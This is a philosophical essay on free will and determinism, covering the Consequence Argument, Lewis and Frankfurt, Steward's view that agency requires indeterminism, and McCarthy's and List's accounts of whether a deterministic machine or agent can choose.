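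**Duties to believe.** Robert Lockie rebuilt the argument in *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018). On his view, a justified belief is one reached by reasoning as one ought, and nobody ought to do what they cannot do. If determinism leaves us unable to reason differently, he argues, it takes away our justification for every belief, including belief in determinism.

Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu find a missing step in Lockie's argument. They grant for the sake of argument that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise, and that "ought" implies "can". It follows that determinists have no obligation to reach a different conclusion, but they may still be obliged to reach the one they do reach, since they are able to reach it. To rule out that obligation, Lockie would need a further principle, that people ought to do something only if they are able *not* to do it. This principle is much harder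 to believe, because most of us cannot help believing that 1 + 1 = 2, yet we have excellent reasons to believe it.

Lockie argues that we could not use the word "justified" if determinism meant that no belief was ever unjustified, just as we could not use "red" if the idea of something not being red made no sense. Elzein and Pernu reply that we can imagine people who ought to have believed something else, even if there are no such people. They say a reasoner needs the ability to tell strong evidence from weak. Lockie also objects that his critics replace duty with another standard, such as reliability, without showing that they could do without "ought" altogether. That objection is fair against some critics, but Elzein and Pernu can keep the duty to believe what the evidence supports, because they deny only that having the duty requires being able to break it.

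### Whether anyone can choose a belief

*Doxastic voluntarism* is the view that people can believe things at will, much as they can raise an arm. Descartes's theory of judgement is a version of it, at least for matters we do not see clearly. Baron notes in *Deliberation and Reason* that other philosophers separate action sharply from belief and think we choose only what to do.

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that believing at will is impossible in principle. To believe something is to take it to be true. People who could acquire beliefs at will would know that they could do so whether or not the beliefs were true, so they could not regard the results as beliefs about how things are. Our inability to blush at will, by contrast, is just a fact about our bodies. Williams's argument seems right for people who remember what they have done, though someone might conceivably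 produce a belief at will and then forget having done so.

In a 1988 paper, William Alston asked readers whether they could start believing now, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a British colony, if someone offered them an enormous sum of money. He thought they plainly could not. He accepted that we influence our beliefs indirectly, for example by choosing what to read, but thought that many apparent cases of choosing a belief are really something else. A commander who does not know where the enemy is may have to pick an assumption and act on it, but need not believe it.

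The self-refutation argument has another problem if Williams and Alston are right that we do not choose our beliefs even if determinism is false. If only chosen beliefs could be rational, libertarians would have no rational beliefs either. A defender could reply that we are free in how we inquire, since we choose which evidence to look for and when to stop looking. People do make these choices, but Strawson's Weather Watchers could draw the right conclusions from whatever clouds happened to pass, so responding correctly to evidence does not seem to require choosing to look for it.

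One can still say that all thinkers choose, but only by using a weaker definition of choice. Clarke describes making up his mind about whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He calls settling a belief in this way a kind of freedom of belief that every rational being has, yet he sees no reason why earlier events could not have determined which belief he would form. If settling a belief in this way counts as choosing, then every reasoner chooses, even one whose beliefs are wholly the product of prior causes.

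### Being free and taking oneself to be free

In a footnote, Kant leaves unproved, as a matter of theory, whether beings who must act under the idea of freedom really are free. He thought this did not matter for morality, because the laws that would bind a free being also bind one that cannot help acting as if it were free. But the question does matter for whether thinkers can choose. Dana Nelkin's *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995) argues that rational deliberators necessarily have a sense of freedom, and that if this sense comes from their rational nature, they are free. Her defence draws on the Kantian view that reason cannot be the source of an illusory idea.

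Luca Zanetti, in the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy*, considers what follows if we can't help presupposing that we are free but have good evidence that we are not. Our minds would then be like a cage built out of false presuppositions. Nobody would want this to be true, but that isn't evidence against it.

According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, all sides accept that deliberation presupposes some belief in freedom but disagree about the content of that belief. Peter van Inwagen argues that people who deliberate between A and B show by their behaviour that they believe they can do either. If determinism leaves only one open, a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, replies that he rationally deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing in determinism.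 His opponents can agree that he deliberated but say that his beliefs were inconsistent at the time.

To show that they were not, Caruso relies on an account by Derk Pereboom, who thinks the "can" in these beliefs may concern only what the deliberator knows. Pereboom sets two conditions for deliberating rationally:

- **Openness.** The deliberator is not certain, of any option, that she will take it or that she will not. She also does not believe that taking it conflicts with anything she is treating as settled.
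- **Efficacy.** She believes that if deliberation led her to judge an option best, she would normally take it on that basis.

Determinists usually meet the openness condition because they know too little about the past and the laws to work out what they will do. The second condition is needed because of a case from van Inwagen. A man in a room with two doors knows that one is locked, but not which. Each door is open as far as he knows, yet it makes no sense for him to deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin points out that he can still deliberate about which handle to try. Determinists seem to be in the man's position all the time, since they believe that every option but one is closed. Pereboom answers that the man does not believe his deliberation would be effective, because if he judged it best to leave by the locked door, he would still be in the room. Caruso, however, can believe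 that he would have worn whichever shirt he judged best. Determinism does not make his deliberation useless, because the deliberation is one of the causes of what he does.

David Widerker, in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019), objects that Pereboom has still not explained why deliberating is irrational in one case and rational in the other. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, also thinks that efficacy is not enough. He takes the hard case to be someone who thinks that nobody ever has real alternatives, since determinists who are compatibilists may think that they do have them. He also thinks that requiring a positive belief about one's options is too demanding. A man choosing between two streets on his way to work may simply assume that both are clear. But he argues that nobody can rationally decide to do something they believe they cannot do, such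 as swim this afternoon.

Chevarie-Cossette gives the example of Skye, who is deciding whether to run or swim and believes that one of the two is impossible for her, though she does not know which. Once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will, and infer that she can. But in the moment between the decision and the prediction, her own beliefs imply that running may well be impossible. The gap is longer if she decides to visit her mother in two weeks and suspects that she won't go. Other people can suspect that they will break a promise and still be sure that they could keep it, but if Skye suspects that she won't visit her mother, she also has to suspect that she can't.

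Pereboom could reply that "cannot" means something different in Skye's case. A locked door stops the man from leaving, however firmly he decides to use it. If the past and the laws of nature rule out Skye's visit, they may do so only through her own wavering, and whether she goes still depends partly on how firmly she decides. So she has a good reason to decide and stick to her decision, even if she thinks only one outcome was ever possible.

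## The case that a determined system cannot choose

In *Metaphysics* (2009), Peter van Inwagen compares time to a road with forks. Jane is deciding whether to confess to a deception or keep it up, and she has free will on this occasion if she can do either. John is wondering whether to leave a room whose door, unknown to him, is locked, so one of the futures he is considering is not open to him. If determinism is true, it can look as if we are all always in John's position.

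This comparison needs further argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), most incompatibilists accept that people's decisions would make a difference even in a deterministic world, whereas John's decision to leave would make none. They therefore need to explain why an option that the past and the laws of nature rule out is closed in a sense that matters for choice.

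### The Consequence Argument

In his Consequence Argument, van Inwagen reasons that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So our acts are not up to us either.

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen gave a formal version of this. It uses two symbols. □*p* means that *p* is logically necessary. N*p* means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". It also uses two rules:

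- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. For example, no one has any choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. Suppose that the sun is going to explode and no one has any choice about that. Suppose also that no one has any choice about whether life on Earth will end if it does. Then no one has any choice about whether life on Earth will end.

Now let *H* be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, and let *L* be all the laws of nature. Let *P* be any truth about what someone did, such as that Anna kept her hand down during a vote. The argument assumes determinism and goes like this:

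1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*). This follows from the definition of determinism.
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)). This is (1) rearranged.
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)). This follows from (2) by alpha.
4. N*H*. No one has any choice about the remote past.
5. N(*L* → *P*). This follows from (3) and (4) by beta.
6. N*L*. No one has any choice about the laws.
7. N*P*. This follows from (5) and (6) by beta.

So Anna had no choice about keeping her hand down. Since *P* could have been any truth, no one ever has a choice about anything. If the argument works, it supports the claim that nothing can choose if its behaviour is wholly the product of prior causes and chance, but only for behaviour that prior causes fully determine.

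Van Inwagen's argument resembles a much worse one. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow, but it does not follow that if this is true, rain tomorrow is necessary. Van Inwagen avoids this mistake because he claims that Anna had no choice about keeping her hand down, not that her keeping it down was logically necessary. He reaches this conclusion by applying beta to two other things she had no choice about, so his argument depends on beta being valid.

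### The untossed coin

The inference rule in van Inwagen's argument is invalid, at least as he first stated it. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed this in 1996 with the example of a coin that nobody tosses, although somebody could have. No one has any choice about the fact that the coin does not land heads, because no one can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, no one has any choice about the fact that it does not land tails. But someone did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

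This refutes beta because alpha and beta together imply that if no one has a choice about *p* and no one has a choice about *q*, then no one has a choice about *p* and *q* together. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) gives the derivation. It is a logical truth that if *p*, then if *q*, then both *p* and *q*. By alpha, no one has a choice about that truth. Applying beta once with N*p* and again with N*q* gives N(*p* & *q*), which is false of the coin. Alpha seems clearly valid, so beta must be invalid.

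Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of N. A truth is now "untouchable" if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* have been false. Someone was able to toss the coin, and if they had, it might have landed heads. So it is not an untouchable truth that the coin did not land heads, and the counterexample fails.

Van Inwagen is less confident in the new rule than he used to be in the old one, but Hausmann thinks that he can afford to be more confident. An untouchable truth is one that would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things they are able to do. If such a truth logically implies another, then the other would also still be true whatever anyone did. That is enough for a shorter form of the argument:

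1. The remote past and the laws, taken together, are untouchable.
2. If determinism is true, they logically imply that Anna kept her hand down.
3. So if determinism is true, it is untouchable that Anna kept her hand down.

Hausmann also derives van Inwagen's revised rule from standard principles about what would have happened if things had been different, which seems to settle validity. But "untouchable" is a technical term, and it is less obvious that the past and the laws are untouchable than that nobody has a choice about them.

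### Breaking a law and causing one to be broken

David Lewis had already given a reason to doubt this in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). Suppose determinism is true and Anna was able to raise her hand but did not. The actual past and laws together imply that her hand stayed down, so if she had raised it, the past or the laws would have been different. A compatibilist may therefore seem forced to credit Anna with an incredible power to change the past or break a law of nature.

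Lewis replied that this runs together two abilities:

- Anna was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
- Anna was able to break a law, by doing something that would itself have been a law-breaking event or would have caused one.

Lewis thought that Anna needs only the first ability. According to his theory, if she had raised her hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before she made up her mind. Then some small event, perhaps in her brain, would have broken the actual laws. That event would have come before her hand moved, so raising her hand would not have caused it. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would differ from Anna, because the stone's flight would itself break a law.

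Some philosophers reject this theory and hold the laws fixed when they consider what would have happened. On their view, if Anna had raised her hand, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. That sounds even stranger, but one can again reply that she would not have *caused* the past to be different.

Van Inwagen's repaired premise about the laws is that no one could do anything such that, if they did it, the laws might have been false. Lewis would deny this, since he thinks that Anna could have raised her hand. He would accept a weaker premise, that no one can cause a law to be false. But then the conclusion does not follow, because Anna may be able to raise her hand without being able to cause a law to be false.

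The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that Lewis is right about the incredible powers, and that seems correct. It also grants that many people will find the first ability hard to believe in. We ordinarily think that the past and the laws limit what we can do. This could mean that we cannot affect them. More simply, it could mean that we can do only what would not require them to be different, in which case the incompatibilist wins. The Consequence Argument does not establish which reading is correct, so we still need an account of what it is to be able to do something.

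### "Could have, if she had chosen to"

The best-known compatibilist account, the *conditional analysis*, goes back to David Hume. On this account, "Anna could have raised her hand" means "Anna would have raised her hand if she had chosen to", or in some versions "if she had tried to". This can be true under determinism, which implies only that, given the actual past, she was not going to choose to. The account also explains what is wrong with beta. On this view, we have no choice about the past or the laws because no one would succeed in changing them by trying, but Anna had a choice about raising her hand because she would have succeeded if she had tried.

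The analysis correctly implies that John could not have left the locked room, because he would not have left even if he had chosen to. But in other cases it wrongly implies that a person could have acted otherwise, or that they could not have.

"Ifs and Cans" (J. L. Austin, 1956) describes a golfer who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try and missed. So someone could have done something even when it is false that they would have done it if they had tried. A defender might say that the golfer has a general ability, because he would hole most putts like this one. That is reasonable, but it replaces the original analysis with a different one.

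Keith Lehrer gave an example of the opposite failure in 1968. A man is offered a bowl of red sweets. They remind him of drops of blood and horrify him so much that he cannot choose to take one. If he did choose to take one, he would, because nothing physical would stop him. The analysis therefore implies that he can take a sweet, when he plainly can't.

Lehrer's case is the more serious one for whether a determined system can choose, because the analysis supposes that the person chose otherwise and leaves open whether they could have. G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that we often would have chosen differently if we had chosen to. But then we can ask whether the person could have made that earlier choice, and so on without end. Some compatibilists now describe the ability to choose as a more complex capacity, which a person can have without using. On their account, the man with the sweets lacks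 this capacity.

The two sides may also mean different things by "can". Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer held that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a native speaker of Estonian can speak Finnish in the sense that she could learn this closely related language quickly, but not in the sense that matters to someone looking for an interpreter. Similarly, raising her hand may be compatible with Anna's health and surroundings but not with the whole past and all the laws of nature. Van Inwagen does not think this dissolves the dispute. He says that both sides are talking about what people ordinarily mean when they deliberate and take themselves to be able to do either thing. If he is right, either he or Lewis has made a mistake, though not a simple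 one.

### Responsibility without alternatives

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt tried to show that this dispute is irrelevant to moral responsibility. He attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to make a particular decision and is ready to interfere with Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though it also seems that he could not have done otherwise.

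Kadri Vihvelin objects that Black never uses his power over Jones, so Jones is at constant risk of losing the ability to do otherwise but still has it. The objection works better for some abilities than for others. If a guard will lock the door as soon as I touch the handle, I can reach for the handle but arguably cannot leave. Similarly, Jones may be able to begin to decide against Black's plan without being able to carry out his decision.

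David Widerker and Robert Kane asked in the 1990s how Black knows when to step in. If some earlier sign guarantees what Jones will decide, his decision in the story is determined, and incompatibilists will not agree that he is responsible for it. Without such a guarantee, Jones can still decide the other way before Black can act. Frankfurt's defenders have answered with more complicated stories, which philosophers still debate. Van Inwagen was not persuaded. *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of his collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists among his conclusions that the ability to do otherwise still bears on whether determined people can be blameworthy.

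Even if Frankfurt was right about responsibility, two views of choice remain open. John Martin Fischer accepts that determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise but thinks that people could still be responsible. Someone who agrees with him might say that in a deterministic world people are responsible for things they had no choice about. Alternatively, one could say that Jones did choose, since he considered what to do and decided for his own reasons, so choosing does not require open alternatives. The story seems to support the second view about as well as it supports Frankfurt's own conclusion, because Black makes no difference to how Jones decides. However, it does not show that a *determined* Jones would have chosen, because the story leaves open whether his deliberation was determined.

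### Steward's argument from action

In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Helen Steward (2012) defends what she calls "agency incompatibilism", the view that nothing in a deterministic world could act. On this view, determinism rules out action even for creatures that are not responsible for anything. If she is right, nothing in such a world could choose either, because only an agent can choose.

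In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward explains the view with a medieval distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate's power to dissolve in water is one-way, because in the right conditions it cannot do anything else. A two-way power is a power to do something or not do it in exactly the same conditions. A person seems to have a two-way power to raise an arm. Steward thinks that only things with two-way powers are agents, and that many animals have them.

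Her main argument, as Clarke reconstructs it, goes roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, it settles some matter at that time, such as whether its leg will move.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, every matter has been settled since the beginning of time, or for ever if time had no beginning.
4. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

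Steward's argument requires only that the particular action did not have to happen. A bored cat that sees a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but Steward thinks the cat still settles which route to take, how fast to go and when to pause. Likewise, a parent whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to do anything except run in, but can go through the front door or the back. Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, adds that people with good reasons for doing one thing need not have been able to choose another while having those same reasons.

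Critics say this sort of freedom is too trivial to matter, since nobody deserves more praise for rescuing a child because they could have used the other door. Steward agrees about the praise, but she thinks alternatives matter because without them there is no agent to praise or blame, not because they make praise and blame fair. This also gives her an answer to Frankfurt. If Black had taken over Jones's brain, the resulting movements would not have been Jones's action, so Jones did have the alternative of not performing that action.

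On Steward's view, a wholly determined robot would move but never act. Suppose that its program, its circuits and the signals from its sensors fix every movement it makes. It might steer around furniture, return to its charger and defeat anyone at chess, but it would not do these things in the sense in which a cat stalks a mouse. Adding a pseudo-random number generator would make no difference, since the generator's output would be determined too. Steward draws a similar contrast between animals and computers. When a computer opens a program, the effects of some of its parts on others explain everything that happens, and the computer as a whole adds nothing.

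Steward thinks that an animal does add something. Typing a sentence requires many events in the brain and muscles to happen in the right order, and it would be an enormous coincidence if nothing coordinated them. She suggests that the whole animal does the coordinating, and that this is more than some of its parts acting on others. But Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, doubts that any of this requires indeterminism. Steward herself allows that a car can demolish a wall even though facts about its speed and mass are enough to bring the wall down. The car and those facts can both be causes, and Beebee asks why the same can't be true of an agent and the events in its brain.

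In her *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014), Steward answers that agency takes more than causing things. A stone's mass helps explain why a window broke, but that does not make the stone an agent. That is true, but it only shows that agency requires something besides causation. Steward says this further requirement is settling, so her case against the robot still depends on the argument about settling.

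### Two kinds of settling

Clarke tries to make the idea of settling precise. An action *a* performed at time *t* settles at *t* whether *p* if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **The action is enough.** Given the actual laws of nature, it is impossible for *a* to take place at *t* and for *p* to be true, or else it is impossible for *a* to take place at *t* and for *p* to be false.
- **Nothing earlier was enough.** There is nothing at any earlier time whose existence then, given the laws, makes it impossible for *p* to be true or impossible for *p* to be false.

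For instance, raising my arm at noon settles whether I raise it at noon, as long as nothing before noon guaranteed that I would or that I wouldn't. In a deterministic world, something before noon would always have guaranteed one or the other, so no action could meet the second condition.

Clarke accepts that "settle" can have this meaning, but denies that it must have it whenever we talk about agents. In his example, he settled what he believed about Oswald only when he made up his mind at the end of his inquiry, even if conditions at the beginning of the world had already guaranteed what he would believe. These are two different kinds of settling, so one does not rule out the other. He makes a similar point about "up to you". If a student asks which of two courses to take and the rules allow both, a professor can say "It's up to you" without taking a position on determinism.

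Steward anticipated part of this in her book, where she discusses a row of four dominoes. The fall of the third can be said to settle whether the fourth falls, even though the fall of the first had already determined that. She thought she could exclude such cases by insisting that an agent settles a matter *at the time* of acting. In her reply she concedes that this does not work, because "settle at a time" is ambiguous in the same way as "settle".

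But Steward says that she did argue for her own meaning. She says that how we conceive of agents is an empirical question, and that she answers it in a later chapter of her book with evidence from developmental psychology as well as from philosophers' intuitions. Babies as young as three months treat animate things differently from inanimate ones. She also cites experiments by Shaun Nichols, which suggest that we think of agents as able to do a thing or not do it, and of inanimate objects as having to do whatever they do. She finds some faults in his work and does not claim that the evidence is conclusive.

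Even if it were, it might not support the meaning she needs. Babies may well see a cat as the source of its own movements, and a ball as something that has to be pushed, without thinking that the cat could have moved differently given the entire past of the universe and all the laws of nature. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would show a three-month-old thinking this. Older children and adults who say that a person "could have done something else" may mean only that nothing was stopping the person. The evidence would fit Clarke's kind of settling just as well.

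Steward thinks we should presume that our concept of an agent applies to something, since a way of thinking that evolved because it was useful probably tracks a real difference between animals and other things. But that difference could be one that determinism allows, such as the difference between things that pursue goals and things that don't.

Steward's remarks about physics weaken her position further. She thinks that we currently have no good reason to believe in determinism, and that physicists are not the only people entitled to a view on it. But she accepts that physics could one day prove it true, and says she would then withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic rather than conclude that no one had ever done anything. This seems sensible, since it is far more certain that people act than that action requires indeterminism. But if we would still call people agents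 after learning that they were wholly determined, we cannot deny that a robot is an agent just because it is wholly determined.

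## How a deterministic system might choose

A falling stone and a chess program can be equally determined, but the program looks as if it chooses. Anyone who thinks a determined system can choose should be able to say what distinguishes it from one that can't. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, and List each give an unusually detailed answer. Both think free will is compatible with determinism, and both build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ideas, but McCarthy concludes that a chess program has free will and List that it doesn't.

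### Dennett on stances and avoidability

Dennett held that we can explain the same thing in different ways. We take the *physical stance* towards a chess computer when we work out what it will do from its circuits and the laws of physics. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as having beliefs and desires, such as a desire to win, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, if the intentional stance yields plenty of useful predictions about a thing, that thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it really has them. This holds even if all its parts are mindless. Dennett thought of each of the roughly hundred trillion cells in a person as a mindless little robot.

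Dennett denied that determinism makes everything inevitable. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, illustrates the idea with a species of animal that has eyes but no blink reflex. Sometimes an object hits one of these animals in the eye and injures it. If the species evolves a blink reflex, its members will often avoid such injuries, even in a deterministic world. In Dennett's view, evolution has made more and more harms avoidable in this way, and human freedom arose from the same process.

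An incompatibilist will reply that in a deterministic world each blow was always going to land or always going to miss. Dennett and Christopher Taylor answered that when we ask what could have happened, we should also consider situations slightly different from the actual one. By that test, Austin's golfer could have holed the short putt he missed if he would have holed it with slightly less wind or with the ball slightly further left.

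This fits much of our ordinary talk about ability, but it does not separate choosing from other ways of avoiding harm. McCarthy points out that a blink is not a choice, and Dennett told him in an email that it involves no significant free will in Dennett's sense. A person does choose when they decide whether to push through some bushes by weighing the risk to their eyes against the advantages.

### McCarthy's two-part mechanism

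According to McCarthy, whether a system chooses depends on how it arrives at its action. In what he called "simple deterministic free will", one part of the system works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. Another part picks the action with the preferred result, and the system does it. The whole process can be deterministic, but the first part uses a theory that leaves open which action will occur, much as a road map shows both branches of a fork but not which one the driver will take.

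McCarthy wrote this down in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if action *a* took place in situation *s*. For a choice between two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, he gives two formulas:

1. Occurs(Does(*actor*, Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)
2. Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = if Prefers(*actor*, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)) then *a*₁ else *a*₂

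Formula (1) means that the actor takes the action that "Choose" selects. Formula (2) means that this action is *a*₁ if the actor prefers the result of *a*₁, and *a*₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who is in situation S₀ and can do A₁ or A₂:

- A₁ would lead to situation S₁, in which John has $2 million.
- A₂ would lead to situation S₂, in which John has $1 million.
- John prefers any situation in which he has more money to any in which he has less.

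These facts only describe what would follow each action, so they do not determine what John does. John has more money in S₁ than in S₂, so he prefers S₁. By (2), "Choose" therefore gives A₁, and by (1), John does A₁. Adding the two formulas turns a theory of what John might do into a deterministic theory of what he does.

The results in such a calculation are rough, partial descriptions, such as how much money John will have, rather than complete states of the world. A system can therefore choose between actions even if it is wrong about their results.

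McCarthy (2000) deliberately leaves praise and blame out of the theory and does not require a system to know that it is choosing. He treats that knowledge as a further ability. A system that can inspect itself after listing its options but before picking one will report that it could do any of them, and he thinks the human feeling of freedom is a report of this kind. He credits the simplest version to a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy, who said, "I can, but I won't." To represent this, a program has to infer that it can reach some situation, that it can also reach a better one, and that it will therefore not do what leads to the worse one.

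### What a part of a machine can do

Greedy John may not have had any option besides A₁. If his world is deterministic, A₂ was never going to happen and appeared only in a calculation. A badly written program could also list actions it cannot perform, such as flying to the moon. McCarthy therefore needs to explain when a listed action is really available.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that could show that it had alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They pictured the world as a set of interacting automata, simple machines whose next state depends only on their present state and the signals they receive. To find out what one automaton can do, we cut the wires that carry its output and send our own signals down them, leaving the rest of the system as it was. The automaton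 *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those wires would bring it about.

Their example has three automata, which all start in state 0 and send whole numbers as signals:

- **Automaton 1** sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step.
- **Automaton 2** keeps a running total. At each step it adds the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3.
- **Automaton 3** sends a 0 at every step.

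The total runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so it is never 1. If we cut the output wire of automaton 1 and send a 1 at the first step instead of a 2, the total becomes 1. So automaton 1 can bring the total to 1, although it never will. Automaton 3 cannot, because whatever it sent, automaton 1 would still send its 2 and the total would skip 1.

This gives a clear sense in which a determined thing can do something it does not do. It resembles the conditional analysis, except that we suppose a different output instead of a different choice. It has a similar weakness. Lehrer's man, who is too horrified by red sweets to take one, *can* take one by this definition, because some sequence of arm movements would put a sweet in his hand.

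McCarthy and Hayes saw that whether a person can do something depends on where we cut him off from the world. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would get him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If we cut further in, at an imaginary "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it. If we kept narrowing the sense of "can", people would eventually be able to do only what they actually do. They thought that this last sense would be superfluous, and that each of the others is useful somewhere. None of these cuts helps with the sweets, because the horror stops the man from making the decision in the first place.

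The answer also depends on how we divide the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Martian who looks at a room full of people and treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. They reply that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, as the Martian will notice when the meeting ends and everyone goes home. They also use a counting argument to show that very few systems split into parts that exchange only a few different signals, so a system that splits neatly in one way is very unlikely to split neatly in another. If this is right, neither our usual division into people and things nor the sense of "can" based on it is arbitrary.

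An incompatibilist can accept all this and still say that automaton 1 could not have sent a 1, given its state and the rule it follows. The Consequence Argument is the same objection applied to people. McCarthy and Hayes defend their definition as roughly the right one for a machine that decides by reasoning, without trying to refute this objection. Until such a machine has finished computing what it will do, it has to treat whatever its outputs could achieve as open. This is close to Pereboom's openness condition, and it explains why even a reasoner whose choice is determined has to consider several options, but it gives an incompatibilist no reason to agree that more than one of them was really open.

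### Same moves, different insides

On McCarthy's theory, whether a system chooses depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour. A typical program for noughts and crosses works out where its possible moves would lead before making one. The game has so few positions that a program could instead look up the current position in a table and play the move listed there. The two programs could make the same moves in every game, but only the one that looks ahead would have free will in McCarthy's sense. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built programs that use a table to play chess endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy thought the full game was far too large for a table and conjectured that any successful chess program must look ahead.

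A program that reads its moves from a table does not seem to choose them. The moves are good only because an earlier computation compared positions, so perhaps the choosing was over before the game began. McCarthy says similarly that people are slow to compare consequences, and that practice often replaces the comparison with an automatic response. If so, a learner who considers whether to brake exercises free will, and an experienced driver who brakes without thinking does not. This is harder to accept than the claim that the program does not choose. We might want to say that the experienced driver also chose, because she could have stopped relying on habit and thought about it, but McCarthy's theory would need an addition to allow this.

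McCarthy suspected that hardly any animals compare consequences. He thought a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly simply reacts to what it sees. To find out whether apes are different, he proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize then hits a baffle that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. With a single baffle, the ape could just learn which way to push for each setting, so McCarthy suggested six baffles with two settings each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. The ape would practise on 32 of them. If it then got the prize in the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was following the prize in its mind from baffle to baffle.

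This would rule out a memorised table, though perhaps not every shortcut. If the last baffle alone determined where the prize went, an ape could learn that one rule and pass, so the experimenter would have to make sure all six mattered. McCarthy hoped someone would try the experiment. Dennett told him by telephone that some recent experiments suggested apes do sometimes consider consequences, and McCarthy accepted that, if so, apes have free will in his sense.

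### List's three conditions

List asks for more than a comparison of results. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

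A mental state is a *difference-making cause* of someone's action if two statements about what would have happened are both true:

1. If the person had not had that mental state, they would not have performed the action.
2. If the person had had that mental state in other, similar circumstances, they would also have performed the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes". If he had not intended to vote that way, his arm would have stayed down. Given the intention, it would have gone up even if the circumstances had been a little different. But his arm would not have stayed down just because the exact pattern of activity in his brain was absent. If one neuron had fired slightly later, that exact pattern would not have existed, but he would still have had the intention and raised his arm.

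This is a good answer to Malcolm's argument that if a man's nerves explain why he climbs a ladder, his desire to get his hat does not. A neuroscientist could object that the whole group of neural patterns that go with the intention would also pass the test. But List could reply that the group is just the intention described in different terms.

Determinism seems to threaten alternative possibilities, though it does not obviously threaten intentional agency or causal control. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, rejects the usual compatibilist solution of reading "could have" as "would have, if". He also suggests that Taylor and Dennett's appeal to slightly different situations may seem ad hoc. He wants it to be unconditionally possible for the agent to do something else, and he thinks this can be true at one level of description when it is false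 at another.

### Determined at one level and open at another

A complete physical description of a person would include what every particle is doing, while a psychological description covers only things like her wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen. People can be in the same psychological state while their particles are arranged differently, but they cannot differ psychologically without differing physically. List calls the state of an agent and her large-scale surroundings, described in psychological terms, her *agential* state.

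In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2020) gives a small numerical model of how the two levels fit together. Suppose the numbers concern Anna and a vote. There are three possible physical histories, and none of them branches because each physical state has exactly one successor.

| Physical history | Probability | Anna at times 0 and 1 | Anna at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Dozing | Hand down |
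| B | 0.3 | Considering the motion | Hand down |
| C | 0.5 | Considering the motion | Hand up |

Anna's physical states in B and C differ from the beginning, but her agential state is the same until time 1 and can lead to either outcome. Given that she is considering the motion, the probability that her hand stays down is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375, and the probability that it goes up is 0.625.

For List, a level is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some time also match forever after. The physical level is deterministic because no two of the physical histories match at any time. The agential level is indeterministic because Anna's agential histories in B and C match until time 1 and then differ. A world can therefore be physically deterministic and psychologically indeterministic without contradiction.

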